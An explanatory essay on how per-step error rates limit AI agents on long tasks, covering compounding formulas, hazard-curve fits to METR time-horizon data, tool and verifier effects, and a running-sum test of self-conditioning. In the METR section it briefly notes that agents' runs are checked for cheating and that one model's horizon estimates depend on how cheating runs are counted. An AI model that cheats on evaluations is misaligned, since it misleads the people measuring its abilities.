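# Tools, verification and per-step error rates in long AI tasks

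## How small error rates decide whether a long task succeeds

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. The model reads the state of a task and decides what to do next, the software around it (the harness) carries out the action, and the result goes back to the model. A long task can take hundreds of these rounds, and one bad round may spoil everything after it. So how long a task an agent can finish depends largely on how often a round goes wrong.

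Suppose an online shop's checkout charges the wrong tax on foreign orders because of a bug that spans three files. An agent might search the code for the tax function, open the file that holds it, conclude that the function ignores the delivery country, edit it, edit the two files that call it, run the project's tests, and repair a call that it missed. Each of these is a step, which is one decision by the model together with the action it causes. A step contains a tool call if the action runs an outside program, such as the search or the file editor. A step in which the model only writes a plan or a closing message to the user contains no tool call. Running the tests is a verification step, which accepts or rejects earlier work, and the test suite is the verifier. A verification step can go wrong like any other step, because the agent can run the wrong tests or misread their output.

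### From error rate to horizon

Let e be the per-step error rate, the chance that a step is wrong, and suppose it is the same at every step. Suppose also that errors are independent, so that thirty good steps make the thirty-first neither safer nor riskier, and that nothing corrects them, so that a single wrong step fails the task. The first step is right with chance 1 − e, the first two with chance (1 − e) × (1 − e), and n steps in a row with chance

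(1 − e)^n.

If fixing the tax bug takes 40 steps, an agent with a 1% error rate per step succeeds about 67% of the time, compared with 96% at an error rate of 0.1%.

The same formula gives the longest task that an agent can do at a chosen success rate s. Setting (1 − e)^n equal to s and taking logarithms of both sides gives the horizon:

H_s = ln s / ln(1 − e).

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) derives this formula under the same assumptions, which it presents as a simplification to aid intuition. Setting s = 0.5 gives the 50% horizon, the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time.

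| Per-step error rate | 99% horizon (steps) | 80% horizon | 50% horizon | Success on a 1,000-step task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 22 | 69 | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 223 | 693 | 37% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 2,231 | 6,931 | 90% |

When the error rate e is small, ln(1 − e) is almost exactly −e, so the horizon is proportional to 1/e, and cutting the error rate by a factor of ten multiplies every horizon by ten. Going from 99% to 99.9% accuracy is such a cut, but on a test of single-step questions it would appear as a gain of less than one percentage point, which looks as if progress is slowing. Sinha and colleagues take their title from the way small gains per step can hide large gains in the length of task a model can complete.

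The 99% column is less cheerful. An agent that gets 99 steps in 100 right has a 99% horizon of exactly one step.

### Scale and shape

A survival curve plots the chance that a run has not yet failed against the number of steps. The hazard rate is the chance of failing at the next step given success so far. Under the three assumptions above (a constant error rate, independent errors and no correction), the hazard rate is e at every step, and the survival curve decays exponentially, like the amount of a radioactive isotope. In *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord applied this model to agents, measuring task length in minutes of human working time instead of steps. The 50% horizon is then the agent's half-life, and doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of finishing one day's work has a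 25% chance of finishing two days' work.

With a constant hazard, the ratios between horizons are fixed. The 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, the 99% horizon about a seventieth, and the 99.9% horizon about a seven-hundredth. An improvement that multiplies all the horizons by the same factor changes only the curve's scale. A change in the curve's shape alters the ratios, for instance by lengthening the 50% horizon while leaving the 99% horizon the same.

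Ord adds that lowering the hazard by a factor of k at all times lengthens every horizon by a factor of k, whatever the shape of the hazard curve, but this is exact only when the hazard is constant. If the hazard rises during a run, halving it throughout less than doubles the horizon, because the added time comes when the hazard is higher.

The shape of the success curve matters because failures on short tasks, those far below the 50% horizon, can have different causes from failures on long ones. Suppose an agent misreads the request at the start of 5% of runs and then errs at 1% per step. Cutting the per-step rate to 0.1% raises the 50% horizon from about 64 steps to about 640. Neither version has a 99% horizon, because at least 5% of runs fail at any task length, so the improvement doesn't help someone who needs 99% reliability.

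The long-task tail is the chance of success on tasks well beyond the 50% horizon. With a constant hazard e of 1% per step, a task of 690 steps, or ten half-lives, succeeds about once in a thousand attempts, and one of 1,380 steps about once in a million. If the error rate is ten times lower, the 690-step task succeeds about half the time, but a 6,900-step task succeeds only about once in a thousand attempts. Lowering a constant hazard lengthens the horizon, but the chance of success still halves with each additional horizon length. For very long tasks to be difficult rather than nearly impossible, the hazard has to fall as the task gets longer.

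Based on later fits of a more flexible curve, Ord concluded in February 2026 that agents' hazard, the chance of failing at the next step, probably declines as a task goes on. This is hard to establish from results pooled across tasks. Suppose half the tasks in a test suite have a hazard of 5% per step and half have 0.5%. Most runs of the hard tasks fail early, so the remaining runs come mostly from the easy tasks, and the pooled hazard declines even though no single task became safer. Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that, in general, a falling success curve across many tasks cannot show how the hazard changes within one.

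### LeCun's argument and the replies to it

The compounding formula is best known as an argument against language models themselves. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, presented it in March 2023 at a New York University debate, *Do language models need sensory grounding for meaning and understanding?*, with a slide headed "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". An autoregressive model generates text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, basing each on the text so far. In *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard in March 2024, LeCun defined e as the chance that any given token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers, and gave (1 − e)^n as the chance that an answer of n tokens is correct. He called the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)". He still called such models doomed in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed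 at NYU seminar*.

The algebra relies on the claim that a model's training text, which people wrote, contains few of the model's own mistakes and few examples of how to recover from them. The forum essay *Contra LeCun on “Autoregressive LLMs are doomed”* quotes a defender of the argument who gives an example from chess. At some point the model writes that a player has taken the queen when nobody has. It then continues as if this were true, which takes it further from its training data and makes another mistake more likely. On this view, halving the error rate only doubles the length of the coherent text.

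One objection is that the argument leaves no room for correction. A commenter on the same essay points out that a model reasoning in writing can put down a wrong answer and then revise it, so the chance of ending up wrong can fall as the text grows. The defender concedes this about factual errors but still worries that very long outputs take the model into situations for which it has no training. *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025) notes that LeCun himself conceded in a 2024 interview that independent errors are a strong assumption.

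In *Beyond Exponential Decay*, Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) dispute the idea that every token carries the same risk. They argue that only about 5% to 10% of tokens depend on distant context, and that the rest become nearly certain as context accumulates. Success then depends on the number k of key tokens, and decays more gently than the formula predicts only if k grows more slowly than the text. They offer this condition as a hypothesis after synthesizing other people's findings, and have not fitted their model to data. The condition is doubtful for agents, because a bug that touches twice as many files probably requires about twice as many important decisions.

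*Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (Miranda, 2026) gives the most useful statement of the dispute. The algebra in LeCun's formula is correct, and with errors of 1% per token, the chance that the output is still correct halves about every 70 tokens. But the formula assumes that the error rate is constant and that errors are independent and can't be repaired, and those assumptions need testing when a verifier can reject a bad step and send the model back. Miranda proposes the right test but reports no results. The formula describes a model writing without feedback, whereas an agent that runs its tests gets information from outside its own text, and the tests will fail whether or not the model's training data contained that particular mistake.

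### How well the formula fits agents

Agents do better than the formula predicts in some tests and worse in others. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on chains of up to 20 dependent subtasks, each a piece of work with a web service, such as renewing an expired login or repairing a rejected request. The rates here are per subtask, not per step, because a subtask may take several steps or share one with its neighbours. GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of the subtasks individually, so the formula predicts that it would pass about 35% of full chains (0.949^20), but it passed 72.7%. Across all the models, on the chains that at least one of them could pass, the predicted pass rate was 41.4% and the actual rate was 74.4%.

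Part of this gap comes from the grading. A chain passes if the final subtask and the earlier results that later work depends on are correct, so an agent does not need to get all 20 subtasks right. The formula would give GPT-5.5's 72.7% for a chain of about six subtasks. Wan and colleagues also point to correlated success, since a model that handles the early part of one of these synthetic environments tends to handle the rest. They do not say how much each factor contributes, and the result is weaker evidence against compounding than its size suggests.

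*Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports the opposite departure from the formula. Qwen3 30B solved 75.8% of short tasks but only 22.2% of tasks four times as long, where the formula predicts 33.0%. The paper attributes this gap to agents persisting in an error once they have made one. That cannot be the full explanation, because the formula already treats the first fatal error as the end. Something must also raise the risk of a fatal error before that point, such as small slips that accumulate or harder parts in long tasks. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) does report that accuracy per step falls from 0.58 in the first third of long runs to 0.44 in the last. The survey *The Horizon Gap* (2026) calls independent compounding a "useful null model", which seems about right, since it provides a baseline and the departures from it are informative.

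### How tools and checks can help

A tool can reduce the number of steps where an agent can make a mistake. Suppose an agent has to rename a function in 60 files. If it edits each file separately, with a 1% chance of error per edit, it gets all 60 right 55% of the time. If it writes one short script to make all the edits, even a 5% chance of error in the script raises the success rate to 95%. The script also works as well on 600 files as on 60, so the chance of success no longer falls as the number of files grows.

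Tools and checks can also make each remaining step less error-prone. For example, the agent can look up a function's documentation before calling it, or the harness can sample several proposals and take a vote before acting. If this divides the error rate by the same factor at every step, all the horizons grow in the same proportion.

A check can also catch an error after it has occurred, while the task can still succeed. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) illustrates this with a small model. At each step, a run without an error has a 3% chance of picking one up, and a run with an error has a 5% chance of failing outright. Without any repair, about 10% of runs survive 100 steps. If a run with an error also has a 25% chance of recovering at each step, about 60% survive. Such a run is five times as likely to recover as to fail, so only one error in six ends in failure, and the long-run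 failure rate per step drops from 3% to roughly 0.5%.

In the same model, recovery raises the 50% horizon from about 44 steps to about 153 but leaves the 99% horizon at four, because so short a run leaves hardly any time for repair. Recovery therefore changes the shape of the curve near its start. Further out, the hazard settles at a new, lower constant, so the chance of success still falls toward zero, but more slowly. These rates are illustrative, and the model assumes that every error is equally repairable. But if the agent misunderstands the tax rule and bases its own tests on that misunderstanding, the tests will pass, and rerunning them won't help.

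All of this requires extra calls. Taking three proposals at every step triples the model's work, and a full test run after each of 40 edits can take longer than the edits. Passing information between model and tool also introduces new errors, such as a wrong file path, a malformed argument, or a correct result copied into the wrong field. Sinha and colleagues point out that even calling the right tool requires reliable execution from the model. Wan and colleagues tested models on chains of 20 subtasks. On the chains that at least one model could pass, 77% of the failed runs reached the correct final state but then returned an answer that the grader rejected. Nearly all of these runs came from two of the synthetic environments.

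An agent can make mistakes when it calls a tool, so a tool improves reliability only if it replaces enough fallible work. One call that replaces n steps, each with error rate e, helps when its own error rate is below 1 − (1 − e)^n. At a 1% error rate per step, that limit is about 3% for three steps and 63% for a hundred. If the agent misuses the tool one time in twenty, the success rate of the three-step job falls from about 97% to 95%, while that of the hundred-step job rises from about 37% to 95%.

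## Success rates by task length in METR's measurements

METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, publishes the best-known measurements of how agents' success falls as tasks get longer. It measures a task's length in minutes of skilled human work rather than in steps. A hazard rate calculated from its data is therefore the chance of failing per minute of human work, however many steps the agent takes to do that work.

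The tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program scores most results. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, professionals with about five years' experience attempt the tasks under generally the same conditions as the agents. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of their successful attempts, so if one person succeeds in one hour and another in four, the length is two hours. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, report that METR had no usable times for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's estimate instead.

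METR then runs each agent six times on every task. The harness gives the agent tools and stops it at a limit on time or tokens, and reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating. A logistic curve is fitted to the results, which in terms of the task length t amounts to

S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where S is the chance of success, h is the 50% horizon and β is the steepness of the curve. The odds of success, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, are (h/t)^β. If β is 1, the odds are even at the 50% horizon, 4 to 1 on tasks a quarter as long, and 99 to 1 on tasks a ninety-ninth as long. Those odds correspond to success rates of 50%, 80% and 99%.

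Two numbers determine the whole curve, and the 80% horizon is read from that curve rather than measured separately. A few unexpected successes on very long tasks can therefore change the 80% horizon even if the agent's results on short tasks stay the same.

In early 2025 the best agent, built on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. METR (2026) reported that horizons grew about sixfold over the following nine months, and its figure for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026, is 11 hours 59 minutes. These figures refer to how long the tasks take people, not how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks that they complete.

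METR's tasks have since become too short for the best models. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current suite, in which only five of 228 tasks take people that long. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that METR's later figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol range from 11.3 to over 270 hours, depending on how runs with cheating are counted, and that METR does not vouch for any of them.

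The horizons are rough estimates, even within the range of the tasks. METR (2026) puts the uncertainty at about a factor of two in each direction, and more for recent models. It also found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks that involve operating a computer by sight. In March 2026, METR described a correction to its fitting method that had cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

### From a half-life to a falling hazard

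In May 2025, Ord tried to explain these curves by proposing that an agent has a constant hazard rate, and therefore a half-life. If the hazard rate is constant, the 80% horizon should be 0.32 times the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the two horizons were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. He also drew exponential curves over METR's results for six agents and judged that they fitted about as well as logistic curves, which have one more parameter, but he did not formally compare the fits.

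Human success rates fell more slowly with task length than a constant hazard would predict. METR's human testers succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. With a constant hazard, they would have succeeded about 0.4% of the time at 12 hours, which is eight half-lives, but they still succeeded more than 20% of the time. Ord suggested that people might be better than AI models at correcting earlier mistakes, but also that pooling people of different ability could produce this slower decline.

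In January 2026, Gus Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a curve that lets the hazard change. His starting point was Peto's paradox in biology. A whale has about a thousand times as many cells as a person and lives longer, yet it doesn't get cancer a thousand times as often, probably because large animals evolved better ways to suppress errors. Hamilton wanted to know whether larger models show anything similar on longer tasks. He used the Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying how machines and patients fail:

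S(t) = exp(−(λt)^κ).

The scale parameter λ stretches or squeezes the whole curve, so halving λ doubles every horizon. The shape parameter κ determines how the hazard changes with length. If κ = 1, the hazard is constant and the formula reduces to Ord's. If κ is below 1, the hazard falls with length. At κ = 0.6, for instance, the hazard at minute 100 is about 40% of the hazard at minute 10. If κ is above 1, the hazard rises, as it does for a car part that wears out.

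Every model in Hamilton's analysis had a κ below 1. He estimated κ at between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading models and about 0.37 for humans. Better models had a much lower λ, but κ showed no clear relation to a model's size or ability. This suggests that progress changed the scale of the curve but not its shape. Hamilton cautioned that the estimates of λ and κ are correlated and come from limited data, especially for older models that failed almost immediately.

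These fits led Ord to give up the constant hazard rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026). He gave little weight to the better fit alone, because a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well. He changed his mind because κ was significantly below 1 for every model, and he read the values as clustering around 0.6.

Ord was puzzled that Claude Opus 4.5 had an impressive 50% horizon but only an average 80% horizon. A lower κ, closer to that of humans, would explain this, but the model's κ was similar to that of other agents, and its λ was similar to that of humans. Ord suspected noise, which is reasonable for a single model but is also a reason not to read much into any one estimate of κ.

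### The two ends of the curve

The shape parameter κ matters most for tasks far from the 50% horizon. On the Weibull curve, success is 50% where (λt)^κ equals 0.693 (the natural logarithm of 2) and 99% where it equals 0.01005. The first number is about 69 times the second, so the 50% horizon is 69^(1/κ) times the 99% horizon, which is 69 times at κ = 1 and about 1,160 times at κ = 0.6. With a 50% horizon of 12 hours, the 99% horizon is about ten minutes at κ = 1 and 37 seconds at κ = 0.6.

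| Curve | 50% horizon ÷ 80% horizon | 50% horizon ÷ 99% horizon | Success at ten times the 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weibull, κ = 1 | 3.1 | 69 | 0.1% |
| Weibull, κ = 0.9 | 3.5 | 110 | 0.4% |
| Weibull, κ = 0.6 | 6.6 | 1,160 | 6% |
| Weibull, κ = 0.37 | 21 | 93,000 | 20% |
| Logistic, β = 0.83 | 5.3 | 250 | 13% |

A low κ therefore raises success rates on very long tasks and lowers them on short ones. It also delays high reliability. METR reports a sixfold increase in horizons in nine months, which means they double about every three and a half months. If that pace holds and κ stays fixed, the 99% horizon reaches any given length about 21 months after the 50% horizon if κ = 1, and about three years after it if κ = 0.6.

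The human row of the table shows how unreliable such extrapolation is. If people succeed half the time at an hour and a half and their κ is 0.37, their 99% horizon is 0.06 seconds, which is too short even to read a task. The fit describes tasks that take minutes or hours, and no data support its prediction for the most reliable range.

The logistic curve in the table's last row has the same height and steepness at the 50% point as the Weibull curve with κ = 0.6. The two curves nearly coincide between 20% and 80% success and separate outside that range. METR's results hardly distinguish the two types. Hamilton compared them using a score that rewards fit and penalises extra parameters, and each type did better for seven models.

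Ord says the Weibull curve gives a 99% horizon one twentieth as long as the logistic curve does. The gap depends on the Weibull's shape parameter, κ. If the two curves match at the 50% point, they differ about fivefold at 99% when κ is 0.6 and about twelvefold when it is 0.37, so a factor of twenty is probably too high for most agents. Ord considers the Weibull slightly more plausible before looking at the data, but concludes that the 99% horizons are deeply uncertain.

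The predictions differ even more for very long tasks. At a hundred times the 50% horizon, the logistic curve in the table gives a 2% chance of success, while the matching Weibull gives about one in 59,000. This difference matters a great deal to someone who can run an agent many times and recognise a success.

More data on easy tasks could settle the success rates for short tasks, but Hamilton estimates that detecting a difference between failure rates of around 0.01% would need more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks. METR publishes no 99% horizon for two reasons. The extra tasks would have to be very short, which makes them hard to design and time, and a few broken tasks could distort the result, since a suite with one faulty task in a hundred can't be used to show that an agent is 99% reliable.

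METR also publishes 80% horizons, which for recent models are much shorter than the 50% horizons. Claude Opus 4.6 has an 80% horizon of 1 hour 10 minutes, about a tenth of its 50% horizon. The 50% and 80% horizons are 6 hours 30 minutes and 47 minutes for GPT-5.3-Codex, and 6 hours 34 minutes and 55 minutes for GPT-5.2. These ratios are well above the 3.1 that a constant hazard implies. But METR reads both horizons off the fitted logistic curve, so their ratio, 4^(1/β), depends only on the curve's steepness β and isn't independent evidence for the Weibull or for any value of κ.

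The steepness may be changing, though. Zhao fitted logistic slopes to ten leading agents in METR's current data. By these slopes, the 50% horizon is 4.0 to 5.7 times as long as the 80% horizon for seven of the agents, and 7.4 to 9.8 times as long for the three with the longest horizons, which are the three models just named. All three entered METR's data after Hamilton's last update.

From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon grew about twelvefold and the 80% horizon about fivefold, on somewhat different versions of the suite. If this difference is real, recent progress has changed the shape of the curve relating success rate to task length, helping more with occasional success on long tasks than with reliability on shorter ones. But METR describes the trends in the two horizons as very similar, and results from three agents near the limit of the suite, where few tasks remain,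 aren't enough to overturn that.

### Whether the hazard falls within a run

Hamilton took the falling hazard as a sign that agents overcome problems as they go. If so, an agent that got through the first hour of a long task would be less likely to fail in the second. But METR compares an agent's results on ten-minute tasks with its results on different tasks that take two hours, and tasks of the same length vary greatly in difficulty.

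METR reports that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each run had been a coin flip, six runs would have had the same outcome on only about 3% of the tasks. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 AI systems. A system's runs of a task all had the same outcome in 83% of cases. The figure would have been about 60% if the runs were independent and task length alone determined the chance of success.

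Such a mix of easy and hard tasks can make the pooled hazard fall even if each task's hazard is constant, as Ord noted in a footnote in 2025. Zhao shows that for every Weibull curve with κ of 1 or less, and every logistic curve with β of 1 or less, some mix of constant-hazard tasks produces exactly that curve. When Zhao simulated one such mix and fitted a Weibull curve to it, κ was 0.532, lower than the 0.6 that convinced Ord.

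Even a hazard that rises during a task can produce the same curve. In Zhao's model, a κ of 0.6 across tasks is compatible with any κ of 0.6 or more within them. The human figure of 0.37 also pools different people, so it can't show that people recover from errors better than agents do.

Human time is also an uneven measure of how difficult a task is for an AI. METR's fit assumes that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian replaced the line with a flexible curve shared by all 26 systems, and found that difficulty hardly changes between two and thirty minutes. Extending the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore a much smaller advance than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A survival model would treat the flat stretch as a period of very low hazard, but the flat stretch doesn't show whether an agent becomes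 less likely to fail as it works. Nguyen and Fithian's model predicted results on held-out tasks better than a METR-style logistic model on all twelve measures they tried.

Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, used a statistical model that lets each task's difficulty deviate from what its length suggests. This changed the 80% horizon by about an order of magnitude. Because the estimate depends so much on how the statistical model treats variation between tasks, the published 80% horizons deserve less confidence than their precision in minutes suggests.

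Repeated runs of the same task can help show whether the hazard changes during a task. Suppose that each task has a constant hazard, that hazards differ between tasks, and that the mix of hazards is the same at every task length. An agent that succeeds twice on a one-hour task has survived two hours at that task's hazard, as it would in one successful run of a two-hour task. The chance of two successes at one hour should therefore equal the chance of one success at two hours. If the hazard instead falls during a task, the second hour is safer than the first, so the single task with the same chance of success is longer than two hours; it is shorter if the hazard rises.

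Zhao applied this test to METR's runs. For GPT-5 in the current data, two successes on a 60-minute task were about as likely as one success on a task of about 83 minutes, which points to a rising hazard. No model's 95% interval clearly indicated a falling hazard. In METR's older data, the intervals for all five leading agents indicated a rising hazard. This held even when Zhao compared only runs launched at different times, so that a shared technical fault could not make them agree.

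The finding that the hazard rises is less certain than the failure to find a falling one. In the newer data, only three of the five leading agents with enough separately launched runs show a rising hazard. When the analysis keeps only tasks with measured human times, none of ten agents does. The test also assumes that a one-hour task behaves like the first hour of a longer one. If long tasks are harder for agents than their human times imply, the same result would appear even if the hazard did not change during a run. The work is a single-author preprint. AI assistants did much of the derivation and coding, and Zhao reports having checked their work.

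METR's data therefore do not support Ord's conclusion that agents' hazard declines as a task goes on, nor do they establish that it rises. The fitted κ is useful for predicting how often an agent will succeed on tasks of a given length from a similar collection, but it doesn't show whether an agent that has worked for an hour without failing is less likely to fail in the next minute than it was at the start.

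### Other kinds of work, and the part played by tools

*Beyond pass@1*, dated April 2026, also measures task length in human time but covers more varied work. It tested ten openly available models on 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing, and recorded 23,392 runs. With a standard harness, the models succeeded on an average of 76.3% of tasks of up to five minutes, 59.8% of those between five and thirty minutes, 50.5% of those between thirty minutes and two hours, and 52.1% of longer ones.

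A constant hazard per human minute fits these measurements badly. If agents succeed on 76.3% of five-minute tasks, it predicts a success rate of about 0.15% at two hours, which is far too low. The average success rate rises from 50.5% to 52.1% at the longest task lengths. That rise is within the noise, but Llama 3.3 70B's rate rose from 37.4% to 54.5%. A survival curve cannot rise, because a run that has failed by the first hour has also failed by the second. The longest tasks must therefore have been easier for that model in some way that human time doesn't measure.

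Tasks that take a person the same amount of time can differ in the number of steps they require. Document tasks that take a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only four to eight tool calls, while software tasks of the same human length need 15 to 25. If each call had a 2% chance of a fatal error, an agent would get through six calls 89% of the time and twenty calls 67% of the time.

The results by type of work fit this explanation. On a score that gives credit for partly finished tasks, agents fell from 0.90 on the shortest software tasks to 0.44 on the longest, but only from 0.74 to 0.71 in document processing. They lost about a quarter of the credit on document tasks that take a person five minutes or less, and hardly any more on those that take over two hours. The cause of the short-task failures has little to do with length, and a lower error rate on later steps would not remove them.

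How task length is measured also affects the paper's claim that success falls faster than the compounding formula predicts. For Qwen3 30B, the prediction of 33.0% assumes that long tasks are four times as long as short ones, but by the paper's own time limits they are at least six times as long. The formula then predicts at most 19%, slightly below the model's actual success rate of 22.2%. Errors may well lead to further errors in these runs, but this comparison can't establish that they do.

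Neither set of measurements isolates what tools contribute. METR's agents already have tools, so a lower λ could reflect fewer mistakes by the model, better use of the tools, or tests that catch mistakes in time. METR (2026) lists research on how different harnesses affect the horizon, but comparing harnesses that all include tools doesn't measure what the tools themselves contribute. Measuring that would require running the same model on the same tasks with and without a given tool.

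*Beyond pass@1* made one such comparison, between agents with and without a notepad. In half of the planned runs, the agent could save notes, which the harness showed to the model at every turn. The notepad didn't help any model on tasks of over thirty minutes. Kimi K2.5's partial-credit score fell from 0.85 to 0.71, and that of Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model fell from 0.71 to 0.58. The paper explains that writing notes uses up steps and that the notes take up more of the context as they accumulate. Both versions of the agent could run commands and search the web, so the result applies only to the notepad.

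## A running-sum test of how errors build up within a run

METR's tasks differ in difficulty as well as length, which makes it hard to tell whether an agent's error rate changes during a run. In *Benchmarking the Residual*, Peng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should attribute benchmark failures to length only after comparing success on the full task with a prediction from matched short stages. That comparison is easiest when every stage is the same small job.

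Sinha and colleagues, who derived the horizon formula, built a running-sum test in 2025. They give a language model a dictionary that pairs 100 common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. At each turn, which counts as one step, the model receives a word, looks up its number, adds it to the running total and answers with the new total. The prompt supplies both the knowledge and the plan, so the test measures only whether the model can carry out the plan. The model has no tools and gets no feedback on whether its answers are right.

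Suppose the dictionary gives alarm 88, coach −31, doubt −64 and cable −32, and the model slips by ten at the third turn:

| Turn | Word | Value | Correct total | Model's answer | Update | Run free of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | alarm | 88 | 88 | 88 | right | yes |
| 2 | coach | −31 | 57 | 57 | right | yes |
| 3 | doubt | −64 | −7 | −17 | wrong | no |
| 4 | cable | −32 | −39 | −49 | right | no |

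The fourth answer is the wrong total, but the model correctly added −32 to its own previous answer. This counts as right for turn accuracy, which measures each update separately. Task accuracy is the share of runs with no mistake so far, so by that measure the run failed at turn 3 and can't recover. Task accuracy plotted against the number of turns is a survival curve.

Most models got the first turn right almost every time. Yet the task accuracy of Qwen3-32B, an open model that answered without reasoning first in this test, fell below 50% within 15 turns. A constant error rate of about 4.5% per turn would produce that drop. Part of the contrast arises because the first turn is easier than the rest. The total starts at zero, so the model only has to look up a number and repeat it. But turn accuracy also kept falling as runs went on, even for models that were almost perfect over the first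 100 turns.

Models stayed nearly perfect over long runs when Sinha and colleagues tested lookup and addition separately, with no total to maintain, so arithmetic isn't the main difficulty. Accuracy declined slowly when the model received each number directly and only had to add it to its last total, and the full task was harder still. About a tenth of the samples counted as errors because they broke the required answer format.

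### Errors already in the context

The fall in turn accuracy has two possible causes. The context gets longer, and models handle long contexts less well. The context also fills up with the model's own mistakes, and a model trained to produce likely continuations of a text may follow those mistakes with more. To separate the two causes, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share of them was wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. When none of the earlier answers is wrong, any drop in accuracy since turn 1 comes from the longer context. Any further drop as the share of wrong answers rises comes from the errors.

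Both causes mattered. A clean history restored much of the accuracy at turn 100, and injected errors lowered it, an effect that Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. Length reduced accuracy less in larger models. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, each with more than 200 billion parameters, were almost perfect at turn 100 with a clean history, but their accuracy still fell as the share of errors in the history rose. Sinha and colleagues also read failed runs from three agent benchmarks and judged that 20% to 48% showed a similar effect.

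Self-conditioning can't explain why half of Qwen3-32B's runs failed within 15 turns, though, because it starts only after the first mistake. It lowers turn accuracy only in runs that have already failed by the strict measure. Turn accuracy averaged over all runs therefore overstates how fast the hazard rises in runs that are still correct. Self-conditioning still matters in practice because many tasks can succeed after a mistake if something repairs it.

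The hazard may rise for other reasons. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, gave Qwen3-8B a 400-step bookkeeping task in which it had to notice records it had seen before. Among steps with no earlier mistake of any kind, the model failed to notice a repeat in 3 of 2,682 steps before step 200 and in 5 of 385 steps after it. These counts are small, and repeats from far back, which are harder to spot, can occur only late in a run.

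Self-conditioning disappeared in Qwen3 models trained by reinforcement learning to reason before each answer. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this training makes a model aim for a correct result rather than a likely continuation. Another possible reason is that the researchers deleted the reasoning of earlier turns from the context, and the models' new reasoning did not refer back to earlier answers. Written reasoning alone was not enough, since Gemma3 models with step-by-step reasoning in their history still did worse when that history contained errors.

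The result for Qwen3 also does not show that reasoning protects models in general. *Pigeonholing* (Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues, 2026) put a wrong answer into the conversation, either as the model's own earlier reply or as the user's suggestion, and then asked for a solution to the same problem. It tested GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the last with up to 2,048 tokens of thinking. Performance dropped by 38% in spatial reasoning and 40% in coding. In this design a model can fail by copying the old answer, whereas in the running sum an old total is rarely the answer to the new turn. Training on conversations with inserted errors helped smaller models recover.

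### How many steps fit into one turn

In another version of the test, the model receives many words at once and returns only the final sum. Sinha and colleagues still count each word as a step, and they searched for the longest list on which each model was right at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 failed on lists of more than six words. With reasoning, the longest lists were 2,176 words for GPT-5, 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet, 384 for Grok 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

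The horizon formula gives an average error rate of about 0.01% per step for GPT-5's result and about 0.05% for Claude's. These rates count only errors that remain in the final answer, since a model can correct a mistake while it is still reasoning.

These are rough figures for 2025 models. The first version of the paper, which Kellogg (2025) quoted in *Bluesky Thread*, credited GPT-5 with "over 1000" steps. The revision more than doubled that number and left Claude's unchanged. The newer experiments on Qwen3-8B and on wrong answers in conversations use different tasks, so they give no comparable step counts.

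Long sums have another weakness as a test, because a network could in principle learn to add a whole list in parallel. Sinha and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with chains of 2 × 2 matrix multiplications, which theorists generally believe must be worked through in sequence. The models couldn't multiply even two matrices without reasoning, but they handled much longer chains with it.

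### What a check gains beyond the error it catches

If errors in the context make further errors likelier, a check that removes a wrong step also lowers the error rate of the steps that follow. Suppose a model errs on 1% of steps when its context is clean and on 3% once the context contains an error. A check catches and repairs nine errors in ten, and any error that it misses fails the run. The rates are invented, but they show how much the clean-up can matter:

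| | 99% horizon (steps) | 50% horizon (steps) |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 1 | 69 |
| Check repairs the error but leaves it in the context | 9 | 306 |
| Check repairs the error and removes it from the context | 10 | 693 |

Removing the error more than doubles the 50% horizon but adds only one step to the 99% horizon, because few short runs contain an error to remove. Removal therefore changes the shape of the curve. The hazard stays at 0.1% per step, whereas it climbs from 0.1% toward 0.3% during the run if the error is left in view.

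The running-sum test supports this argument only indirectly. The researchers wrote the clean histories and knew every correct total, whereas a real verifier can miss an error or reject a correct step. The model also had no chance to repair errors, since task accuracy does not count a corrected total as a success.

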